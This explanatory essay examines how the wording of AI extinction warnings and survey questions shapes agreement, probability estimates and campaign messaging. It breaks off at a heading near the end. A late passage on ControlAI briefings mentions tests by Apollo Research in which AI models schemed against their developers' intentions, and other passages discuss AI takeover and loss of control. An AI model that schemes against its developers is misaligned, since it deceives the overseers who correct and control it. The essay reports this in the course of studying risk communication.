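Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 2,407 US adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, a few days after its publication, and adjusted the results to represent the adult population. It estimates that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. On a separate question about support, 58% were in favour and 22% opposed.

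People could agree without thinking extinction was likely. When the same respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median was 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of the population would have answered zero. The average was 26%, which overstates how worried the typical respondent was.

Other groups responded very differently to the same words. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed in a July 2023 YouGov poll, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. The low figure among students fits Rethink Priorities' finding that Americans aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, although Rethink Priorities expected a majority to agree even in that group.

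Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the CAIS statement and why. Its analysis, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, covers the comments of the 342 who disagreed. One researcher sorted the comments by theme, and a second checked the sorting. A comment could count under several themes.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
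| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI would not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

These percentages cover only the people who disagreed. The 36% is about 123 people, or roughly one in nine of the whole sample, which the researchers did not weight to match the population. People may also invent reasons for an opinion they hold on other grounds, so answering their objections might not change their minds.

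Some of the objections correspond to details the sentence leaves out. One respondent couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably and concluded that extinction was nowhere near. The statement refers only to "AI", whereas the press release specified "advanced, future AI systems". Adding "future" to the statement would have made clear that the warning was not about assistants like Siri. It might not have persuaded these respondents, however, because many of them thought that nobody needs to work on a future danger now. They also needed an argument for preparing early.

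### Whether the comparison caused the main objection

The statement's wording makes it easy for people to disagree by naming something more important. The word "priority" makes people think about rankings, and the statement lists two other risks to rank AI against. Many of the comments made this comparison. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Another didn't like AI much but thought it unfair to put it on the same scale as large world crises. These people might still support action on AI, since they objected to its ranking and not to the concern itself.

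The word "alongside" makes the statement harder to interpret. Rethink Priorities suggests that people could take it to mean that AI is just as important as the other risks, that it is roughly in the same class, or only that it is one of the risks governments should deal with. A respondent who disagrees with the strongest of these readings might still accept the weakest.

But people ranked AI low before they had read the statement. In April 2023, a month before it was published, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. Pandemics got 8%, not far ahead of AI, even though Covid-19 had given people good reason to treat them as a priority.

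In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The survey suggested no causes, so respondents typed their own answers. An AI model sorted these into categories, and the researchers checked the sorting and weighted the results to match the adult population.

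| Cause | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% |
| Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction | 42% |
| Pandemics | 37% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% |
| Natural disasters | 10% |
| AI | 9% |

The two dangers in the Center's comparison were thus the second and third most common answers. The statement omits the most common answer, climate change, which American objectors brought up particularly often. Younger objectors were more likely than older ones to mention other priorities (43.3% against 27.8%), which would fit a greater concern about climate, but this finding was exploratory and the sample was small.

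Most likely, the wording encouraged people to express their disagreement as a ranking, but many of them already ranked AI below other dangers. The surveys can't show how many would have agreed with a different sentence, because every respondent saw the same one. A split-sample experiment could settle this by showing one group the full statement, another a version that ends after "global priority", and a third a sentence saying only that people should reduce the risk of extinction from AI. If the comparison causes much of the objection, agreement should be higher in the two groups that don't see it.

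More people also cite AI as an extinction risk when it is offered as an option. In a 2023 YouGov poll, Britons chose up to three causes of extinction from a list, and about 17% chose "AI/robots", nearly twice the share who later named AI unprompted. For climate change, the pattern was reversed, with 38% choosing it from the list and 58% naming it unprompted. Respondents seem to have picked only about two items each from YouGov's list, so lower figures are to be expected for most causes, which makes the higher figure for AI more notable. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may find the danger plausible once someone mentions it, or that they think of it themselves but worry about looking silly. A one-sentence statement might help in both cases, by bringing the idea to mind and by showing that respectable people share it, but this leaves open whether talk of extinction persuades anyone.

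### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" means superintelligence. The six-word title makes a much bolder claim than the Center's statement. "Anyone" excludes the comforting thought that only a careless company or a hostile country would be dangerous, and "everyone" excludes any smaller disaster.

Grammatically, the title is a conditional. It makes a claim about what would happen if someone built superintelligence and makes no claim that anyone will. To get from the title to a prediction, a reader has to combine two probabilities:

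chance of extinction this way = chance that someone builds it × chance that everyone dies if they do

If there were a 90% chance that someone would build superintelligence and a 90% chance that it would then kill everyone, the chance of extinction would be 81%. If the chance that anyone would build it were only 10%, the chance of extinction would be 9%, but the title would be just as true. A person who expects governments to forbid superintelligence could therefore accept the title and still be fairly optimistic.

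Listeners can easily miss the condition in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Several AI companies have announced that they are trying to build superintelligence, so people may assume that the "if" is already settled and hear only "everyone dies". They would then probably think Yudkowsky and Soares are predicting doom, when the two wrote the book to persuade people not to build superintelligence. No published experiment seems to have tested how people understand the title.

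The title also omits two qualifications that matter to the argument. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to a superintelligence built with techniques and understanding anything like today's. Some people who agree with them are also less certain than the title suggests. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi endorsed the slogan but explained "dies" as meaning that "probably everyone on the planet literally dies". Adding "probably" to the title would bring it closer to his view but make it a worse title.

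The typical listener at a talk about the book also left thinking that catastrophe was likely, but without the certainty expressed in its title. Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026 for about 13 minutes, then had a longer discussion with the physicist Greg Kestin, who put counterarguments to him. They surveyed the audience before and after the event. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe and permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Those who chose to attend were already far more worried than most people, and some may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk.

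### A short statement with a policy

Unlike the Center for AI Safety's statement, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* includes a policy. In 30 words, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 71,000 people have signed. The Center described an earlier total of over 50,000 as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, with religious leaders, five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and right. People who disagree about other things can still sign a statement that includes a policy.

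It does give them more to argue about, starting with the conditions for lifting the ban. A reader of thezvi's post asked whether any technology had ever met both conditions, since people had panicked about everything from the printing press to mobile phones. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that a ban would need some form of global enforcement, and that the power to enforce it could itself be dangerous. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour were far easier to implement.

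Adding a qualification to a statement can create a new objection while removing an old one. Ball wrote that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had declared that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He was concerned about the "until proven safe" part, because he didn't see how existing research could continue under such a rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had supposed that the organisers included the condition as a compromise to attract people like Ball. thezvi doubted that Ball would have kept quiet about a permanent ban. The qualification was also misread, since the statement requires scientific consensus, not proof, and doesn't contain the phrase "until proven safe".

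The definition of superintelligence is also disputed. An introductory paragraph describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the statement itself doesn't define it, so people who see only the 30 words have to supply their own definition. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban in September 2026. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a much lower threshold. A system would count if its abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. The bill also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

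An AI might equal a good professional at programming, translation and mathematics but be poor at managing a long project. It would not be a superintelligence by the institute's definition, because it would not significantly outperform everyone at nearly everything, but a court might well decide that it was one under the bill. Someone who signed the 2025 statement could therefore oppose the Act without contradicting themselves, even though a headline such as "ban on superintelligence" would fit both. Gizmodo called "superintelligence" a "nebulous term without a clear-cut definition". This vagueness matters more in a law with prison sentences of up to 20 years than in a general warning.

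### One warning at three lengths

A made-up example shows what a speaker gains and loses by adding words to the same warning. The shortest version has six words:

> AI could kill every human being.

The phrase "every human being" excludes unemployment, biased software and even a disaster that kills most people. "Could" makes the claim a possibility rather than a prediction, though a listener may not notice it. The sentence is still consistent with a threat from today's chatbots, a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, or a chance of one in a million.

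The next version has 22 words, the same as the Center's statement:

> If companies build AI far more capable than people before anyone can reliably control it, that AI could kill every human being.

The condition makes clear that the deaths are avoidable. "Far more capable than people" excludes Siri, and "before anyone can reliably control it" excludes the terrorist, whose AI does what he wants. The Center's statement makes a comparison and claims a priority, while this version explains when the danger arises. It would give people less reason to argue about nuclear war, but it would also attract fewer signatures, because people who mainly fear misuse would not agree with it.

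The longest version has 60 words, and its probability is invented for the example:

> Several companies are trying to build AI far more capable than people. Nobody knows how to control it reliably. If it pursued a goal its makers did not intend, it could kill everyone to stop people from interfering. The chance of this by 2050 is about 10%. Governments should ban such systems until experts agree they are controllable.

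Each addition again rules something out, and most of them also give critics something new to reject.

| Addition | What it rules out | Who may now object |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are trying to build it | The idea that the danger is purely hypothetical | People who think the companies will fail |
| The AI would kill people to stop them interfering | A machine that kills out of malice | People who expect extinction to happen in some other way |
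| About 10% | Both near-certainty and a negligible chance | Anyone with a very different estimate |
| By 2050 | The far future | People who expect it much sooner or much later |
| A ban until experts agree | The idea that nothing can be done | People who share the fear but want a different policy |

A journalist with room for one line would probably cut the long version to "it could kill every human being" and leave out the control problem, the date, the probability and the ban. The 22-word version states the condition first, in the same sentence as the deaths, so a journalist who quotes the whole sentence includes it.

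## How wording changes the answers people give

Campaigners who put a probability in a warning usually take it from a survey, and the figure can depend heavily on how the researchers asked. In an extreme example, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, and the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%. When the institute had people from the same sample give the chance as "1 in X", next to a list of events with known odds, the median was 1 in 15 million.

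### 5% or 1 in 15 million

A chance of 5% is 1 in 20, so the first answer is 750,000 times as large as the second:

15,000,000 ÷ 20 = 750,000

Answers about extinction caused by AI fell almost as far, from 2% (1 in 50) to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while 1 in 15 million means about 530. A government would have to treat extinction as one of its main concerns if it believed the first figure, but might reasonably spend the money on road safety instead if it believed the second.

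The 5% had looked plausible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the tournament's medians as 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, people with a record of predicting short-term events accurately. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the public survey in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said he had first thought the institute could have just asked random people on the internet.

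The "1 in X" question came with ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Karger expected the examples to help because people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalled a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing extinction, but answered "maybe 15%" when asked whether she meant zero.

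Percentages make very small chances hard to express, because most people answer in whole numbers. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes a 2018 survey in which 395 Americans typed a percentage into a box. For extinction within 50 years, 34% wrote 0 and 19% wrote 1, but only about 5% wrote anything in between. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely will tend to write either 0, which means impossible, or 1, which means 1 in 100, and neither matches what they believe.

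The examples may also have distorted the answers through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Including 1 in 10 million in a list makes such answers seem normal. When the institute removed the rarest examples in a follow-up, several respondents picked the lowest number left. Karger said they might be badly wrong about the size of the risk, or might just be trying to say that it was very low. If people only mean that the risk is very low, an answer of "1 in 15 million" is hardly a numerical estimate.

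Because the format and the examples changed together, the survey can't show how much each contributed. A reader of the institute's announcement suggested testing them separately. One group would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Another would answer in odds but see everyday examples, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or a lifetime risk of dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the second group still gave tiny answers, the odds format would be mostly responsible for them.

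Even identical questions can produce very different medians. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg ran several online surveys about extinction within 50 years. Two of them used the same wording and had more than 200 people each, but their medians were 1% and 0.00001%, a factor of 100,000 apart. This can happen when many answers are near zero and many others are 1% or more, because a few extra people in one group can shift the median from one to the other. The 2018 survey randomly varied whether the question said humans would "go extinct" or "be wiped out", and the answers did not differ significantly. Replacing one plain phrase with another seems to matter much less than the scale on which people answer.

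### Whether experts would do the same

A member of the institute's staff, replying to readers in a personal capacity, thought the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public. Most of the experts had already formed views on these risks, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader accepted this but replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only 10,000, the expert median of a few per cent that people now quote would become negligible. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the "1 in X" question on either group.

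The experts may also have been anchored by the tournament's background material on AI, which listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5%. The AI experts' final median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%. They could have arrived at this figure independently, but someone who privately thought the chance was 1 in a million would have known how far their estimate was from everyone else's.

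In 2025 a critic of a later report by the institute cited the 750,000-fold gap as proof that wording can bias a survey. One of the report's authors replied that the critic had confused framing, which is mainly about how a question is phrased, with the problem of measuring very low probabilities. The reply doesn't make the 5% any more reliable, but it suggests that a more neutral phrase may not fix the problem, because people may have no definite number in mind for such small chances.

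Researchers can test question formats by asking people in different ways about risks with known probabilities, such as dying from lightning or a falling fridge, and seeing which format produces the most accurate answers. Karger said that early results from a few hundred people showed some formats working better than others. Researchers would find it harder to establish whether the best format for lightning is also the best for extinction, because nobody knows the true probability of extinction.

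### Tasks, occupations and the date of human-level AI

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers with several versions of the same questions since 2016. Its 2023 survey drew responses from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

One group of 1,714 respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, the two dates should be close. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than 60 years.

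Grace and colleagues do not know why, and the gap may not be due to wording alone. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and then name a job that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would use the machines, although the instructions told them to consider only what was feasible.

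In the survey's other, cleaner comparison, half the respondents received fixed years and gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone by each one, while the other half received fixed probabilities and gave the year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), an account of another survey of AI researchers, shows how similar the two versions look. People say either how likely a milestone is within 1, 5 and 10 years, or how many years it will take for the milestone's probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

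In the 2023 survey, answers to the fixed-years version of the question put the 50% point for machines doing every task 34 years away, while answers to the fixed-probabilities version put it 17 years away. A person with a settled view would describe the same curve either way. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. The 2047 date is therefore a compromise between two groups whose answers differed by a factor of two because of how the question was worded.

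Wording explains only some of the variation in these surveys, because the researchers' expectations also changed after a year that included the launch of ChatGPT. The combined forecast in 2022 was 37 years, and even the wording that produced slower forecasts in 2023 gave an earlier date.

### Four questions about extinction from AI

AI Impacts also varied its questions about the worst outcomes. The table gives the median answers from the 2023 survey.

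| What respondents estimated | Median |
|---|---|
| The chance that the long-run effect of AI better than humans at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The chance that they do so within 100 years | 5% |
| The chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% |

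The last row describes a narrower event than the second, because AI advances could also cause human extinction without people losing control of an AI, for example through a war fought with AI weapons. The narrower event can't be more likely, but its median was twice as high. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, so respondents gave it a higher probability. The median also stayed at 5% when the question included a limit of 100 years. That is logically possible if people expect any disaster to come within that time, but 5% may just be a convenient answer for something unlikely and serious.

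The share of respondents who put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question. A campaigner could therefore cite the survey to say that more than half of AI researchers see such a chance, while a sceptic could cite it to say that fewer than two in five do. None of the four questions was about extinction alone, so headlines that report "a 5% chance of human extinction" leave out the respondents who had permanent disempowerment in mind.

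All these figures date from the autumn of 2023, and AI has advanced so quickly since then that they are a poor guide to what researchers believe today. AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 data in December 2024 and answers to questions about its methods in October 2025, but neither was a new round of the survey. The wording effects will probably outlast the forecasts, since the gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations appeared in all three rounds.

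### A share of a panel reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute began a newer series of surveys in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports the first three waves. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers, but one question still went wrong.

The panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels and independently develop cures for cancer. The experts predicted what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, incorrectly presented their answers as probabilities, stating that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

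A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win, so the expected vote share is not the chance of winning. Likewise, a panellist might be sure that progress will be hard to classify and that 23 of the 100 members will call it rapid. They would answer 23% while believing there was no chance that most of the panel would choose "rapid".

Now take a panellist who really does see a 23% chance of rapid progress. Suppose she expects 90 members out of 100 to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10 to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The share she should expect on average is

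0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 10% = 28.4%

The institute scored these answers by squared error, which rewards giving the average, so her best answer is about 28% even though her probability is 23%. Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey, and at least one respondent later admitted answering as if the question were about the probability. Nobody can now tell how many others did the same.

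Two readers pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected the report and the announcement. In the corrected version, the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will say the rapid scenario matches best. This is accurate but much less useful to someone who wants to know how fast AI will progress. The word "best" also matters, because panellists had to choose one of three scenarios, so a world with even less progress than the slow scenario would still count as "slow".

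It was sensible to ask about the expected vote, because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count the panel's votes and score each prediction against them. The error affected one of 18 questions, and Karger replied that it did not greatly affect the report's main findings. However, that question was the most likely to make headlines. Asking for the probability first and the expected vote afterwards would have kept the two separate.

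### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

Wording can also change how bad people think an outcome is. Parfit expected most people to think that the first 99% of deaths matter more than the last 1%. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a similar comparison on 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. They asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, or the one between that catastrophe and one that kills everyone. They counted participants who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad.

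Chance decided which version of the comparison each person read. The table shows the approximate results from the British public.

| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people, with no further information | 23% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% |
| It leaves people unable to have children but kills nobody | 47% |
| It kills people, and the text spells out the long-term consequences | 50% |
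| It kills people, and any survivors would go on to a very long and much better future | 77% |

Parfit's prediction was right for the plain version of the question. Most people evidently thought about the deaths themselves, and the first 80% of deaths outnumber the last 20% by four to one. When the victims were zebras, or when nobody died and humanity had no more children, there was less immediate human suffering to think about and more people noticed what would be lost for ever.

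The fourth version reminded people that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe but never from the larger one. The plain version already implied most of this, since the larger catastrophe would leave no one to have descendants. The reminder roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit, but half still did not, so some people hold the opposite view even after thinking about the future. The last version added that the future would be wonderful, and agreement was higher, at 77%. Those people were responding to new information, so a speaker who doesn't know that the future will be wonderful can't claim that 77% of people share their view.

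For many listeners, the word "extinction" mainly conveys a very large number of deaths, so a speaker concerned about the loss of all future generations has to mention that loss explicitly.

People can want governments to prevent extinction without finding it uniquely bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2023) ran six studies with 2,541 people in the United States and China, who thought that preventing extinction deserved far more of society's resources. The median US estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, the same as in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of graduates. But participants thought the chance would have to be around 30% before extinction became the highest priority. Both figures were given as percentages, so it is hard to know how much the gap between them matters. People who would have answered "1 in 15 million" if asked for odds might also have set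 a much lower threshold.

### "Global warming" and "climate change"

Researchers have tested names for climate change far more often than names for extinction. In the early 2000s the Republican strategist Frank Luntz advised his party to say "climate change", which he thought sounded less frightening than "global warming". Villar and Krosnick (2011), in *Global Warming vs. Climate Change, Taxes vs. Prices*, tested his prediction by randomly varying the name in a national survey. Americans as a whole rated the problem equally serious under either name. Contrary to Luntz's prediction, Republicans found "climate change" more serious, while Democrats found "global warming" more serious. A similar experiment in 31 European countries found no difference.

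Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, found a larger effect on belief. In their experiment with 2,267 Americans, 60% of Republicans accepted that "climate change" was happening, but 44% accepted that "global warming" was. Among Democrats the figure was about 87% for both. However, people who read "global warming" judged whether the world's temperature had been "going up", while those who read "climate change" judged whether it had been "changing". Someone can consistently believe that the temperature changes without believing that it has risen, so some of the 16-point gap may come from the different claim.

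Stronger names for climate change have done little to change what people are willing to do. *Climate Change Terminology Does Not Influence Willingness to Take Climate Action* (Goldwert et al., 2024) compared several expressions, including "climate crisis" and "climate emergency", among participants in 63 countries and found no effect on willingness to act. By then most people had heard about the subject for years, so a new label could tell them little. Wording might matter more for a less familiar danger, as the tests of names such as "longtermism" suggest, but climate research offers little evidence that a more alarming synonym produces action.

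### What people hear in "very likely"

A speaker can avoid numbers and call a disaster "unlikely" or "a real possibility". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, gives such phrases fixed meanings. "Very likely", for instance, means a probability of at least 90%.

Readers often understand the IPCC's probability phrases differently from how its scientists intend. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each phrase was meant to convey. Many put "very likely" well below 90%, and even those who could consult the IPCC's definitions tended to choose values that weren't extreme enough. Budescu and colleagues (2014) repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages, and people's interpretations were again too close to 50%. Readers came closer to the intended meaning, and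 distinguished the phrases better, when the sentence itself included the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

The same tendency makes low probabilities sound higher. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for chances below 10%, but many readers take it to mean a considerably higher chance. An expert who calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" to reassure people may therefore worry some of them more than "about 2%" would have.

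Vague words can mislead experienced officials too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, military reviewers told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. David Gray, the officer responsible for the phrase, had meant odds of about three to one against. According to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, he later believed that his imprecise language had contributed to the disaster.

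### Quoting a number with care

Gray's mistake is a good argument for numbers, and the 750,000-fold gap is a good argument against trusting them too far. A careful speaker can use both a word and a number, and say where the number came from. "AI researchers think there is a 5% chance of extinction" would be better as:

In a 2023 survey, the typical AI researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

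This is longer and harder to remember, but it gives the date, the wider outcome and the effect of the wording. A speaker with room for only one figure should use the question that best matches the claim, even if another question produced a more striking answer. For example, a warning about the next 100 years should use the question with that time limit.

A forecast should also be quoted with its conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that, if AI progress is rapid, experts saw a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without that condition, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. Quoting the 25% without the condition makes the experts' forecast sound much gloomier than it was.

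Figures from the general public need the most caution. A median answer of 5% on a form that required a percentage does not show that the public believes there is a 1 in 20 chance of extinction. The answer of 1 in 15 million is equally weak evidence that people secretly think the danger is negligible. Speakers giving their own estimate can state it both ways ("5%, or 1 in 20"), which adds only four words and lets listeners notice if one version sounds wrong to them. A comparison with a familiar risk can also help, provided the speaker has not chosen it to make the number look large or small.

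## Whether to lead with extinction or with nearer harms

Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone can open with that fear, or with the jobs AI may take and the children it may harm. Both openings are emphasis frames, and people who want similar laws disagree about which works better. Some campaigners believe that talk of extinction makes the public stop paying attention. Others have built a campaign on the word "extinction" and think the results justify it.

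### The case for jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues expect governments to side with AI companies unless voters rank AI among the most important problems, so they judge a message by whether it gets people to make political demands. In November 2025 they argued that warnings of extinction had failed by this standard. The 2023 statement had attracted heavy press coverage, but there was little evidence that it had made the public more interested in regulating AI.

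Trippenbach and colleagues expect *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to catch people's attention and then be dismissed. They argue that people avoid thinking about death. They also cite terror management theory, which holds that reminding people of death makes them defend the beliefs they already hold.

Most people also greatly underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months becomes about a thousand times larger in five years. Many arguments that AI could soon be dangerous depend on growth of this kind, because AI systems may help build better AI systems. The predicted dates sound absurd to a listener with no feel for compounding.

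The remaining explanation is that people engage with issues they can relate to their own lives. Parents can imagine losing a child more easily than an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the 2023 statement and after an international summit on AI safety that November. Searches rose in August 2025, when newspapers linked a 16-year-old's suicide to his conversations with an AI.

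This psychology is plausible, but it comes from research on other subjects. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no experiment showing that these effects occur in response to warnings about AI, and that search data are volatile. One of their own examples also counts against the first explanation. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion. They answer that many people at the time remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, so the danger did not seem remote. That may explain why viewers could relate to the film, but it doesn't explain why a film about mass death did not drive them away.

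The case for leading with nearer harms also depends on whether concern about them would lead to policies that reduce the risk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues think that anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for companies and protection for whistleblowers, and that governments could then use the same rules against much larger dangers. But they accept that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. Concern about jobs looks even less likely to lead to useful rules, because a government that worries about unemployment may pay for retraining, which would do nothing to keep a superintelligence under control.

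### Eighteen messages on six themes

Trippenbach and colleagues ran their MaxDiff survey on 20 and 21 October 2025. The 1,063 US respondents picked the best and worst of four messages at a time. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

| Theme | Overall result | Differences between groups |
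|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Best average score | Did especially well with people aged 65 and over |
| Children | Also strong, and the most consistent across its three messages | Did especially well with women and people aged 65 and over |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Weak | Did best with people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Weak | Did better with people aged 35 to 44 |
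| Existential risk | Worst average score | Fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, and last or second to last in most groups |

The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but the result for the youngest adults contradicts this. The exception is hard to interpret because the scores are relative. People aged 18 to 24 may find extinction more compelling than older adults do, or they may just care less about messages on children, which would raise the scores of every other theme. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that this age group was the most likely to disagree with the statement on extinction, so it would be rash to conclude that young people are especially receptive to it.

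The sample was large enough for its purpose. Each respondent answered 15 questions, so the survey showed each message about 3,500 times in total:

1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3,543

The small number of messages is a bigger problem. Each theme had only three, so one unpopular message could greatly lower a theme's average, as seems to have happened with mental health. Respondents strongly disliked one of its messages, a first-person story about an AI therapist that made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore". Excluding that message, respondents picked the mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. Three different messages about extinction might likewise have scored better or worse.

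Since the ranking is relative, the extinction messages could have come last even if all 18 had moved people. Respondents also had to choose between themes, but in real life a person can worry about both their job and extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a politician, but the survey gave respondents no chance to do either. Their focus groups give a reason to doubt that jobs, the winning theme, would produce much action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

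Trippenbach and colleagues are also advocates. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and an agency called Blue State, and their paper recommends a campaign strategy. But they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want such warnings to fail with everyone else.

### How ControlAI talks to legislators

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has taken the opposite approach. Its staff meet British legislators one at a time and tell them that AI could cause human extinction. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) explains how she does this.

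She avoids opening with the bare claim that AI poses an extinction risk. A legislator will ask "How so?", and she would then have to prove it on her own authority, which she lacks as a policy adviser. Instead, she quotes the 2023 statement and hands over the list of signatories. She explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are (two of the scientists behind modern AI) and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Legislators scan the list, and some remark on seeing Bill Gates. The question then becomes why the people who build this technology are worried about it, which she can explain from the beginning.

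The named signatories give a legislator a reason to hear out an argument about superintelligence that might otherwise sound outlandish. They also give the legislator something easy to repeat. García Martínez points out that politicians who back a campaign have to explain their support to colleagues and constituents, and few could reconstruct a technical argument.

Some legislators object that company heads exaggerate AI's power in order to attract investors. García Martínez considers this a fair concern, but replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars to criticise their companies. These examples address the suspicion about motives, but they don't show that the signatories are right.

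Another difficulty was that some legislators knew AI only from everyday use. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and not even good ones. She found that it helped to give real examples of worrying behaviour, such as AI models scheming against their developers' intentions in tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

### How many legislators signed

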